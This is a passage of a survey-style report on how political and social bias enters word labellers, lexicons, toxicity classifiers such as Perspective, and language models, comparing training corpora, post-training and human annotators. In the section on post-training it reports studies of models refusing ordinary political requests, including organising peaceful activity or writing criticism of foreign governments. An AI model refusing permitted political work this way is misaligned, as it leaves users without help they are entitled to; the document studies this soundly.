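State media can also reach a model after training, because many systems search for documents and add them to the question before the model answers. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues added articles from a country's state media, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments publish mainly for foreign readers. A word labeller that searches the web before it decides could be biased in the same way, even if its training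 text was balanced.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

Research on left and right in Western politics relies more on correlations. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and a third labelled the document's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare.

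| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
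| Preferred answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most documents had no political leaning. Among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, most of all in the post-training data. The classifier's errors could have pushed the ratio of left to right either way. In a test on news articles, it found only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones but 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the true ratio is higher. But its instructions listed "death tax" and "pro-life" as right-leaning terms, and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning ones. "Estate tax" is the legal name of the American tax, so the classifier may have counted some dry legal writing as left-wing. A word labeller's bias can thus come from a written rule in its prompt, though someone who saw only the labels might blame its training data.

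The team then measured each collection's position on each policy issue as

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 80 supporting documents and 20 opposing ones, for example, the score would be 0.6. They compared these scores with the models' own positions, which they found by asking whether the models agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides. Different wordings and repeated runs gave 2,160 answers for each statement.

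The correlation between data and model averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.66 and not statistically significant for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. Each correlation was calculated from only eight issues. The pre-training collections also had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model's positions would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues state that their results don't establish a cause. Establishing one would require changing the political content of the data and retraining the model.

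*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reached similar conclusions about C4, an older web corpus behind the Google models T5, PaLM and LaMDA. The paper examined 15 political topics and found that C4 leans clearly left on social questions such as abortion and gender equality but is fairly balanced on economic ones. The researchers also trained models further on text from C4 and found evidence that the corpus's bias can pass into the models' answers.

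OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a consultancy's summary of this study, reports a left-leaning tendency on 73 per cent of the topics. The correlation between the corpus and the model's answers was 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, though the Gemma result was not statistically significant. The researchers rated the documents by having a language model play people with different politics. For one editorial on tax reform, the ratings ranged from −0.2, slightly left of centre, to 0.6, clearly on the right. The measured bias of a corpus therefore depends partly on which readers the model imitates.

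### Corpus or post-training

The main rival explanation is that developers set a model's politics in post-training, through the examples they choose, the people who rate its answers, or rules about what it may say. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in seven open model families. In six of them, post-training moved the answers on international politics towards the developer's country or region. The base models were often much more neutral. Since both versions had the same pre-training, the corpus alone can't explain the change.

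Base models are hard to question because they were trained to continue text and often ignore instructions. Their answers vary a lot and can average out to something that looks neutral. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 took mostly weak positions, but in the same direction as the post-trained versions. Post-training may therefore make an existing leaning easier to see, as well as adding a new one.

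Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining the model's internals or its word predictions instead of asking it for opinions. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the internal structure of the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and concluded that post-training changed it only shallowly, leaving the partisan structure intact. Llama 3.1's post-training did not use reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the result may not apply to models that use it heavily. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and also works for base models.

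Refusals provide stronger evidence for the developer's role. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave ten models identical political requests set in China, in other countries or in fictional places. Models from Chinese developers refused much more often when the request was about China. Their refusals depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and they even refused some requests to organise peaceful support for it. Training text full of praise for the government is unlikely to teach a model to refuse such requests, so a rule or deliberate training is a more likely cause. Pan and Xu compared nine models on 145 political questions and attribute the Chinese models' behaviour to government regulation introduced in 2023, according to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*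 (2026).

American models also refuse some of these requests, but the cause is less clear. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, an article for Fortune, reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about countries that restrict speech, and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those restrictions don't apply. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning usually mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. It could have learned about the laws from the corpus and acquired a general caution about illegal requests in post-training. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same company, refused none of the requests, so training on web text doesn't inevitably produce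 this behaviour.

Western models' tendency to lean left may come from the usual goals of post-training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that these goals, to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, overlap with left-wing principles. If so, a developer could produce a left-leaning model unintentionally, even without left-leaning raters. OLMo 3 has a high ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content in its post-training data, which fits this argument, but its base model also leans left, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

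The gap between Chinese and English answers could also come from either the corpus or post-training. Post-training done mostly in English may make the English answers more critical of China and leave the Chinese answers closer to the corpus. DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap because its English answers were already very favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* was designed to catch such cases by comparing different models within the same language. In this comparison, V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times the average model's. This suggests that the developer has a large influence, but developers choose both the corpus and the post-training, so the result does not separate the two.

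The subject may also affect whether the language of a request or the model's country of origin has more influence. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) tested American and Chinese models with 36,000 writing requests on 60 political issues. The language of the request mattered most on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while the model's country of origin was the better predictor on American government and foreign policy.

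Both the training corpus and post-training seem to affect a model's answers. Waight and colleagues changed the corpus but not the post-training, and the answers changed. *It's the humans, not the data* compared models trained on the same corpus before and after post-training, and found that their answers differed too. Comparing the size of the two effects would require combining several corpora with several kinds of post-training in otherwise identical models.

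### From answers to word labels

The judges in these studies rated whole answers or recorded whether a model agreed with a policy. None of the studies measured is-a statements or labels for single words. A model could write warmly about China's parliament and still label the word "parliament" neutral. The question about autocracy comes closest to a test, because "China is an autocracy" is an is-a statement and the scripted news changed the category, but this was one printed example out of 144 questions.

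The search for copied text is more relevant than the tests of chatbots to a concept graph that software builds by counting. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, nearly a quarter of the documents about party plenums contain wording from state articles. If a program searched those documents for Hearst patterns, the copies could inflate its counts of any is-a statements in that wording. Waight and colleagues didn't measure how many such statements the articles contain, so the effect on a graph could be large or negligible.

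The closest evidence on labels from language models comes from reward models, which developers use in post-training to score a model's answers. A reward model starts as a language model, then learns from people's choices between answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a possible answer to a question, which is close to what a word labeller does. Reward models built on Llama preferred different kinds of words from those built on Gemma, and the researchers traced the differences to the base models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same human choices.

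Two labellers trained on identical human ratings can therefore score the same word differently, much as classifiers with different embeddings did. The study sorted the words using lists from the psychology of language and covered values in general, so it is weaker evidence about partisan terms such as "death tax".

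## What deployed and published word labellers flag

In the experiments, researchers knew what they had changed, but someone who sees a flag in a real tool has to infer what caused it. This is easiest with published word lists, whose developers usually describe how they made them, and much harder with an online service that returns only a score.

### Labels learned from verbs

A connotation is a feeling that a word evokes, even if the word is factual. "Arthritis" and "funeral" have negative connotations, and "health" has a positive one. Feng, Bose and Choi (2011), in *Learning General Connotation of Words using Graph-based Algorithms*, inferred a word's connotation from the verbs people use with it. People usually prevent things they dislike and praise things they like, so a noun that often follows "prevent" probably has a negative connotation.

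The researchers chose 20 verbs that tend to have pleasant objects, such as "enjoy" and "win", and 20 that tend to have unpleasant ones, such as "suffer" and "avoid". Using Google's counts of short word sequences from the web, they linked each verb to the words that followed it. They then scored the words and verbs together with algorithms designed for ranking web pages. Links to negative verbs made a word's score more negative, and links to negative words did the same for a verb. The algorithms also labelled verbs outside the original 40 as negative, including "investigate" and "apologize".

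The list of positive verbs includes "advocate", "promote" and "support", and the list of negative verbs includes "protest", "condemn" and "criticize", so the software tends to treat whatever people campaign against as unpleasant. If opponents of a carbon tax write about it more than its supporters do, the software will probably give the tax a negative connotation. The method also ignores negation, so "don't condemn the strike" counts as negative evidence about the strike.

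Feng and colleagues asked people to rate samples of the words. Among words that occurred with both kinds of verb, the raters agreed with one of the two best algorithms on 57 per cent of a sample from its top 5,000. Agreement rose to 76 per cent when neutral ratings also counted as agreement, so the raters considered about a fifth of these words neutral. A simple count of verbs and phrases did slightly better, with 62 and 81 per cent. The newly found negative words included "doubter" and "bloodmobile", a vehicle in which people donate blood.

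*ConnotationWordNet* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to treat each meaning of a word separately. Its graph has about 115,000 words and 63,000 meanings from WordNet. Every word and meaning except the starting verbs begins with an equal chance of being positive or negative. The software then repeatedly adjusts each one's chances to fit its neighbours in the graph.

A small calculation shows how quickly the software can become confident. Let ε be the assumed chance that a verb and its object have opposite connotations. If a word has links to n negative and p positive verbs whose connotations are certain, and no other links, then

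odds that the word is negative = ((1 − ε) / ε)ⁿ⁻ᵖ

With ε at 0.1, one negative verb gives a 90 per cent chance that the word is negative, and two give almost 99 per cent. The best version of the graph ignored how often each verb and word occurred together. This partly protects against copied slogans, since a thousand copies of "prevent the Harbour Plan" would create only one link. But a rare word can get a confident label from very little text.

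ConnotationWordNet also has no neutral category. Kang and colleagues report that it agreed with crowd workers on 85 to 87 per cent of words, but they counted a word as positive unless its average rating was below zero, so a word that every worker rated neutral would have counted as positive. The result is therefore weak evidence that the lexicon could identify neutral words. A developer could treat words with a probability near 50 per cent as neutral, but would have to choose the cut-off.

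Most flags in these two lexicons come from how people used the words on the web. The published procedure is good evidence for this, because nobody labelled most of the words by hand. The written rules provide no neutral label, which affects every word. The counts can't show whether anyone censored the web pages before Google collected them.

### Labels learned from Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view, and editors often leave a short comment to explain a change. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, used these comments to find loaded words. They collected 7,464 articles that had been in neutrality disputes, with all their earlier versions, and took 16,819 short edits from revisions whose comments mentioned point of view. In one of these edits, an editor changed "liberated"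 to "captured" in a description of Israeli forces taking the eastern half of Jerusalem.

The researchers used part of this collection to make a lexicon of 654 lemmas (dictionary forms of words). A word qualified if editors had replaced or deleted it in at least two of the edits and it occurred in at least two articles. The list includes "abortion", "same-sex" and "execute". Hube and Fetahu (2018), in *Detecting Biased Statements in Wikipedia*, objected that it also includes "america", "person" and "historical", which don't introduce bias by themselves.

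These entries probably appear because the list separates words from their sentences. An editor can have a good reason to remove "historical" from one sentence without considering it a loaded word. Recasens and colleagues give another example, "point out", which suggests that a claim is true. One editor replaced it with "say" in a sentence about a conspiracy theory. Another inserted it in a sentence about slavery, so that the text no longer presented the cruelty of slavery as one man's opinion. A list can only include "point out" or omit it, and either choice would be wrong for one of these sentences.

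The researchers intended the lexicon as one of many clues for a program that finds the loaded word in a biased sentence. The program chose the same word as the Wikipedia editor in 34 per cent of 230 test sentences, compared with only 10 per cent for Wikipedia's own written list of words to avoid. But the lexicon's 654 lemmas contributed little to the program's success, and the researchers suspected that the lexicon was too closely fitted to the edits they had learned it from.

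Other researchers have nevertheless used the list to judge text. OpenNews' *Analyzing Emotional Language in 21 Million News Articles* describes a Qatar Computing Research Institute study of articles that 15 American news organisations published in 2013. At all 15, words from the list were more common in articles on controversial topics than in others. The list also predicted whether a topic was controversial better than four general dictionaries of emotional words did. The Huffington Post, the Washington Post and the New York Times ranked highest for using charged words on controversial topics.

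This result may be partly circular. "Abortion" is on the list, so an article about abortion will score higher just for naming its subject. OpenNews acknowledges that the flagged words may also come from people the reporter quoted.

The cause of these flags most resembles human annotation, with Wikipedia's editors as the annotators. Unlike paid annotators, they chose which articles to change, so the list probably overrepresents the subjects they argue about. A single active editor could have put a word on the list by replacing it in two articles. A critic can check this because Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, with the editor's user name and comment.

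People can see exactly what an edit changed and still disagree about whether it was neutral. In one of the paper's examples, an editor changed "pro-life law" to "anti-abortion law". A defender could argue that this replaces a campaign's name for itself with a description of what the law opposes. An opponent of abortion could object that the new wording defines the movement by what it is against. To judge whether Wikipedia's editors favoured one side, someone would have to check whether they also replaced "pro-choice" with a plainer description about as often, which Recasens and colleagues did not report.

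### A lexicon that started from a partisan encyclopedia

Hube and Fetahu wanted a longer list, so they started with text they expected to contain a lot of loaded language. They trained word embeddings on 11,793 articles about politics from Conservapedia, an online encyclopedia written from a conservative point of view. Then they looked up the words closest to politically sensitive terms, such as "media", "immigrants" and "abortion", and picked those that seemed to express a strong opinion. The words near "media" included "arrogance", "whining" and "blatant". This gave them 100 starting words.

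They expanded the list with embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Searching for the neighbours of single words gave poor results. The words closest to "indoctrinate", for example, included "emigrates" and "helmswoman", which only occur in similar grammatical positions. The researchers therefore divided the 100 words into ten groups, averaged the embeddings in each group and took the 1,000 words closest to each average. The results for the group with "indoctrinate" then included "hypocritical", "vilify" and "demeaning". After one more round, the lexicon had 9,742 words.

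Although the list came from Conservapedia, it could well be stricter with conservative writers than with liberal ones. Hube and Fetahu used the site as a source of loaded words, so the list flags the words that the site's writers use to attack their opponents, and conservatives and liberals may favour different insults. The second step may reduce this effect, because the Wikipedia embeddings also added words such as "homophobic", which liberals often use as a criticism. The researchers did not test whether the list treats the two groups differently.

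The researchers did show that the lexicon is unreliable by itself. Almost 20 per cent of the lexicon words in their test sentences never appeared in a biased sentence. "Decried" appeared both in a sentence that crowd workers considered biased and in a plain report that a senator had decried a $10 million cost as wasteful. They therefore combined the lexicon with other clues, such as the neighbouring words, and trained a classifier on crowd workers' labels for sentences from Conservapedia.

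The classifier correctly labelled about 73 per cent of sentences from Conservapedia. It flagged 36 per cent of 8,302 sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers checked 100 of its most confident flags and judged 66 of them correct.

Two researchers chose this lexicon's starting words, the use of words in Wikipedia determined their neighbours, and a written rule set the number of neighbours at 1,000. The software therefore adds 1,000 words even if only the first 300 are loaded. The full classifier also uses crowd workers' judgements, so it can flag a sentence for a different reason than the one that put a word in the lexicon.

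### A list written by hand

In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses a language model to judge whether news text is biased. The model plays three roles, looking for biased wording, for evidence and for slanted framing. If the results are unclear, the system weighs the three verdicts against each other. It gives a claim of bias no weight unless the claim quotes the text, but gives a claim of neutrality some weight even without a quotation.

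The role that looks for evidence uses a lexicon of loaded terms that the researchers wrote and scored themselves. Mildly loaded terms score 0.60, moderately loaded terms 0.70, strongly loaded terms 0.80 and very strongly loaded terms 0.90 or more. Sixteen terms that are usually neutral score below 0.60. "Alleged", for example, scores 0.40 because lawyers and journalists use it neutrally, according to a note in the program. The program ignores matches that score under 0.45, so it never flags "alleged".

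"Champion" has a similar note about its neutral use in sport and advocacy, but its score of 0.50 is above the limit. The program also looks for terms inside longer words, so "champion" would match "championship" unless one of the system's other lists prevented it. The scores and the limit are written rules in the published code, and they are enough to explain why the program treats "alleged" and "champion" differently, without reference to web text or annotators.

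Joshi and colleagues tested how much the exact scores matter. They ran the lexicon on 1,173 text samples that contained at least one of its terms. For each sentence, the program selects the matching term with the highest score as evidence. They then made the scores coarser and checked how often the program still selected the same term.

| Change to the scores | Evidence that stayed the same |
|---|---|
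| 19 different values reduced to 8 | 99.7% |
| Only the four main levels | 96.7% |
| No scores | 90.7% |

The scores make little difference because they mainly determine which term the program selects when a sentence contains several. If there is only one, the program selects it whatever its score, so it usually doesn't matter whether a term is scored 0.70 or 0.80. Whether the term is on the list matters much more, and the researchers decided that without independent raters. They tested the selected evidence but not the system's final verdicts, which also depend on the language model.

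Another list contains 234 protected terms that the system must not treat as loaded, such as "interest rate", "vaccination" and "polling day". The researchers wanted to stop the model from flagging ordinary words that often occur in political arguments. They consulted sources such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for climate terms and the World Health Organization for health terms. These are reasonable sources for technical vocabulary, but someone who distrusts those institutions could think the list protects one side's language. That critic can at least point to a specific entry and propose a change.

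Even when a tool follows a written rule, its published word list may be incomplete, so it's important to check. The released data files contain 449 terms, but the running system uses 793. Another 342 are only in the program's source code, as the researchers disclose. Someone who searched only the data files for a flagged term might not find it and wrongly conclude that the language model had flagged it.

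The model makes many of the decisions. The role that uses the lexicon counts for 25 per cent of the system's overall bias score, and the role that looks for biased wording counts for 50 per cent. A flag from the full system can therefore come from the lexicon, the model's training, or both. On 4,121 expert-labelled sentences, the full system wrongly flagged 288 and missed 341. Many of the wrong flags were on factual reports about politics, or on reports of crimes and disasters where emotional words were unavoidable.

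### Perspective's scores for religions and names

Perspective, a service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, estimates how likely people are to see a comment as toxic. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and news publishers including the New York Times used it to help moderate comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

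Soon after Speer published a demonstration of a biased sentiment classifier, ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reported similar results from Perspective.

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% |
| Islam is a major world religion | 66% |
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% |
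| Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |

Each pair differs by only one word, so the comparison is good evidence that the word changed the score. The post also attributed the bias to word2vec embeddings, claiming that Perspective relied on them and worked just like Speer's demonstration. ConceptNet corrected this in April 2018, after contact with the Perspective team, saying that the service was not built on word2vec but had learned the same biases anyway. The cause may not matter to a user whose comment was wrongly flagged, but it matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, because replacing embeddings that the system doesn't use would achieve nothing.

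The Perspective team instead said that the system had no inherent bias against non-white names, but gave higher scores to words missing from its vocabulary, including names like "DeShawn". This could have been tested with invented names that have no ethnic association, which should also have scored high if the team was right. But the explanation can hardly apply to "Islam" or "Mexican", which are common words.

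Perspective's training comments better explain the results for words like these. According to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), most of the training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were labelled "toxic". The labels were mostly correct in context, because people often used the terms in abuse. Suppose that 80 of 100 comments containing "gay" are insults and 20 are harmless. Even if annotators labelled all 100 correctly, a classifier could learn that "gay" is a sign of toxicity. In August 2017, Perspective gave "I am a woman" twice the toxicity score of "I am a man".

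This is a case of skewed text, but the skew could have several causes. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) mentions the mix of people who write online, prejudice among the annotators, and the way developers choose comments for labelling. For example, if developers pick comments from heated arguments to collect enough abuse, they will miss many harmless uses of the same words, and the corpus will be more hostile than the website it came from.

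Jigsaw reduced bias in its toxicity classifier for some terms. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the classifier's first and fifth versions on template sentences that differ only in the group they name. The first version did poorly on "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and the fifth treated the groups much more evenly. Such sentences help find this type of bias, but they cover only a narrow range of what people write.

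The public demonstration page also began to show "not toxic" for any text below a certain score, although the underlying model had not fundamentally changed, according to ConceptNet. This written rule could hide a difference between two names' scores without removing it.

### Biases that outsiders could measure but not explain

The cause of other biases in Perspective is still unknown. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service too often flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that a group has adopted for itself. German text got higher scores than comparable text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

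The flags on African American English could come from the annotators' own views, their instructions or the choice of comments. Jigsaw did not publish enough about the annotation to separate these causes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the public definition of toxicity covered only rude or disrespectful comments that were also likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Some flags may therefore come from an instruction that users of the service didn't know about.

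Jigsaw also updated the model without giving researchers version numbers to refer to. When one team rescored a large collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent. Someone who saw a political phrase suddenly lose its flag might have suspected outside pressure, even if the cause was a routine update.

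Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026 and that the company won't help users move to another service. Researchers will then be unable to run new tests. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which researchers can search for patterns, but they won't be able to change one word in a sentence and get a new score. The team has asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines, which would let researchers test some of the explanations.

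Jigsaw published evidence that its own tool, Perspective, was biased against the sentence "I am a gay man" and ran a public competition to improve the results, which is rare for a commercial provider. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's many known faults don't mean it was worse than services that nobody can inspect.

Its replacements make some causes easier to identify and others harder. Detoxify, an open alternative, learned from the data of Jigsaw's competitions, so it may have inherited the judgements of the same annotators. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that receive a definition of harmful content in their instructions each time. Critics can read that definition if the operator publishes it, but the model's training still affects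 how it applies the definition to a word.

### Optional advice and automatic removal

Developers often describe word labellers as advisory. Recasens and colleagues imagined a tool that highlights up to three words for an editor to reconsider. Joshi and colleagues call their system "a tool for awareness, not an automated censorship mechanism" and recommend human review before important decisions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* likewise states that Perspective is not intended for fully automated moderation.

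This is a good defence when a writer can see the flag and ignore it. A highlighted word is still in the text, and the writer may know context that the tool lacks. Mistakes also do less harm in this setting. If a tool flags three words and only one is loaded, an editor loses a few seconds.

Critics who see ideology in these tools can reply that even optional advice implies that some words are normal and others aren't. If a tool repeatedly flags one camp's vocabulary and not the other's, it could influence writers who never think about why. Researchers could test for this bias by giving a tool matched sentences from both camps and comparing its errors. Joshi and colleagues present one left-leaning and one right-leaning sentence, both of which their system flags, but their main results don't separate errors by political side. Without such comparisons, there is little evidence that these lists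 favour one camp or that they treat both equally.

The defence fails when a developer uses the scores to delete text automatically. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind removed text that Perspective flagged as toxic from the training data of language models. Because of Perspective's errors, this kind of filtering disproportionately removes African American English and text about gay and transgender people. The people who wrote the text don't see the flag, so they can't object.

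Filtering can also pass a bias from one labeller to the next. If a labeller wrongly flags many friendly sentences about a group and a developer deletes them, a new labeller trained on the remaining text will probably label the group more negatively. Without a record of the deletions, an investigator could not tell this well-meant filtering from government censorship.

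## How people judge which words are loaded

Developers test a word labeller by comparing its output with human judgements, and they built several published lexicons from such judgements. A tool that is 85 per cent accurate gave the same answer as some group of people on 85 per cent of the examples. The usefulness of that figure depends on whether other people would agree with that group.

### Biased words in political blogs

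Yano, Resnik and Smith (2010), in *Shedding (a Thousand Points of) Light on Biased Language*, asked crowd workers in the United States to judge 1,041 sentences from six political blogs, three liberal and three conservative. Five workers judged each sentence, which they saw without its context or the name of the blog. They rated how biased the sentence was, chose the political direction of the bias and ticked the words that made it seem biased. The workers also answered questions about their own politics.

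One sentence described Senator Arlen Specter as "comfortably ensconced as a Democrat in name only". In the researchers' more neutral version, Specter would have no incentive to side with Democrats more often if he had no challenger.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance would produce 50 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.55 means the judges agree on 77.5 per cent of cases.

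Agreement between workers averaged a kappa of 0.55 on the strength of the bias and 0.50 on its direction. These figures come from the 50 most active workers, after the researchers removed one who rarely agreed with the others. When workers disagreed, it was mostly about how strong a bias was or whether they could tell its direction, and they very rarely chose opposite directions. The researchers published no agreement figure for the words that workers ticked, although a word labeller depends on that judgement.

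Yano and colleagues ranked the words by the average share of judges who ticked them. "Bad" came first with 0.60, followed by "personally" with 0.56 and "illegal" with 0.53. "Woman" (0.52) and "Americans" (0.51) ranked above "torture" (0.47). "Woman" doesn't favour a side by itself, so its score must come from the sentences it appeared in. A word needed only five appearances to qualify, so a few sentences could put it near the top. Yano and colleagues also thought that "death tax" would seem biased in almost any sentence that doesn't quote it, whereas "GI bill" (a law on benefits for veterans) would not. This was their own judgement, not a result from the crowd.

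Moderate judges saw less bias than partisan ones did. Liberals saw conservative bias twice as often as liberal bias, while conservatives labelled more sentences as biased in both directions. Only 48 judges were conservative on both social and economic issues, and they supplied 608 of the 5,205 judgements. With so few conservatives, it's hard to tell whether the liberals were lenient towards their own side or the conservative blogs used more loaded language.

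Experienced judges also disagree. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers who had done such work before marked biased words in short news statements. Their agreement was 0.47 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three marked the same 119 words. Only two marked another 97, and the group settled those by discussion. In a sentence about abortion and the American elections, all three marked "grappling", two marked "curdling" (said of the economy), and one marked "on abortion rights". They eventually accepted "curdling", so the final labels don't show that it was a less clear case than "grappling".

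### Annotators' stereotypes and hate-speech labels

Opinions about the people a text describes can also affect a label. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) tests for this effect in individual annotators, a finished set of labels and classifiers trained on those labels.

The researchers began with 857 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims, communists and liberals, for warmth and competence on an eight-point scale. They then decided which of 56 social media posts about these groups were hate speech. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

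For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they labelled 3 per cent more of the posts about it as hate speech. Across the whole scale, that adds up to about 23 per cent more labels. Warmth had no significant effect. People also disagreed less about posts on groups they considered competent, with each point lowering the odds of disagreement by about 25 per cent. (The paper's printed formula for disagreement actually counts the people who agreed. This is probably a slip, but otherwise the result would be the reverse.)

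The team then studied the source of the posts, the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 trained research assistants had labelled 27,665 posts. The paper's earlier version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), reports a kappa of only 0.23 for these labels, but 0.67 on a measure that allows for how rare hate speech is. The higher figure means that about five of every six pairs of labels agreed. Kappa can therefore be low even when labels usually agree, if most posts are obviously harmless.

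Nobody had asked the assistants about their stereotypes, so the team estimated society's stereotypes from word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, measuring how close each group's name was to lists of words for warmth and competence. The assistants again agreed more about groups stereotyped as competent, but they were less likely to label posts about these groups as hateful, the opposite of the result for ordinary participants. The researchers suggest that the assistants, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, had learned to watch for attacks on marginalised groups. The corpus may also contain more hatred of marginalised groups, whereas the first experiment used seven posts about each group.

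Finally, the team trained three kinds of classifier on the labels, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts were about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. With the language model BERT, these errors fell by 20 per cent for each extra point of competence and by 8 per cent for each extra point of warmth, though the paper doesn't make clear how large a point is on the embedding scale. BERT wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3 per cent of those that mentioned "Buddhist". The results for hateful posts that the classifiers missed were inconsistent.

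This is good evidence that stereotypes and labels are related, but weaker evidence that annotators' prejudices caused the classifiers' mistakes. One of the classifiers used only word counts from the labelled posts, so its errors can't come from stereotypes a language model learned in earlier training. They could still come from the posts if a group's name appeared mostly in abusive ones, as happened with Perspective's training comments.

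### Recognising a stereotype

People may agree about which stereotypes exist even when they disagree about whether a word is offensive. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to search for associations, so researchers did not have to decide in advance which prejudices to test.

The algorithm sorted American first names into 12 groups by the similarity of their embeddings. The groups differed by sex, age and ethnicity, although the algorithm had no information about these traits. It also sorted 30,000 common words into 64 categories, such as food or jobs. In each category, it picked the three words most strongly associated with each group of names, then checked whether the association was stronger than a random arrangement would produce. In the word2vec embeddings, for example, a largely Hispanic group of names was associated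 with "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported".

Crowd workers then paired sets of words with groups of names, without seeing the algorithm's answer. They chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would have matched the algorithm about one time in eight. The workers' most common choice matched the algorithm's 65 per cent of the time. Other workers rated how offensive the matching associations were.

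| Embeddings | Associations found | Workers' choice matched | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, news | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText, web | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe, web | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The matches show that the embeddings contain stereotypes many Americans recognise. They don't show that the workers believed them, because Swinger and colleagues asked about society's stereotypes and paid workers a bonus for giving the same answer as most others. Only the 37 per cent of workers who passed a test on the names could do the matching. The question about offensiveness relied more on personal judgement, and the researchers did not report how much the workers agreed on it.

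People can disagree even when they are asked for facts instead of opinions, as crowd workers did about Catalonia in Demartini's *Implicit Bias in Crowdsourced Knowledge Graphs* (2019). Kraft and Usbeck think the news people follow and the debates around them play an important part in such answers. A more precise question, such as whether Catalonia is part of Spain under Spanish law, would probably get more consistent answers. But some supporters of independence reject Spanish law as the standard, so they could still call the resulting graph entry partisan.

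### Differences by party, country and group

Newer studies have found party differences in some tasks but not in others. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), people judged comments on news about LGBTQ+ subjects. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either did with Republicans. Agreement between LGBTQ+ annotators and others (kappa = 0.449) was lower than between Democrats and independents, but higher than between Republicans and either group. A developer who balanced the panel by sexual orientation but not by party would therefore have missed the larger source of disagreement.

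The effect was much smaller in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), which used a politically mixed panel to label comments about Covid vaccines. The annotators' party affected how they classified a comment's subject but had no significant effect on their labels for vaccination or regret. Even on the subject, Democrats agreed with Republicans about as much as with independents (kappa of 0.51 for both).

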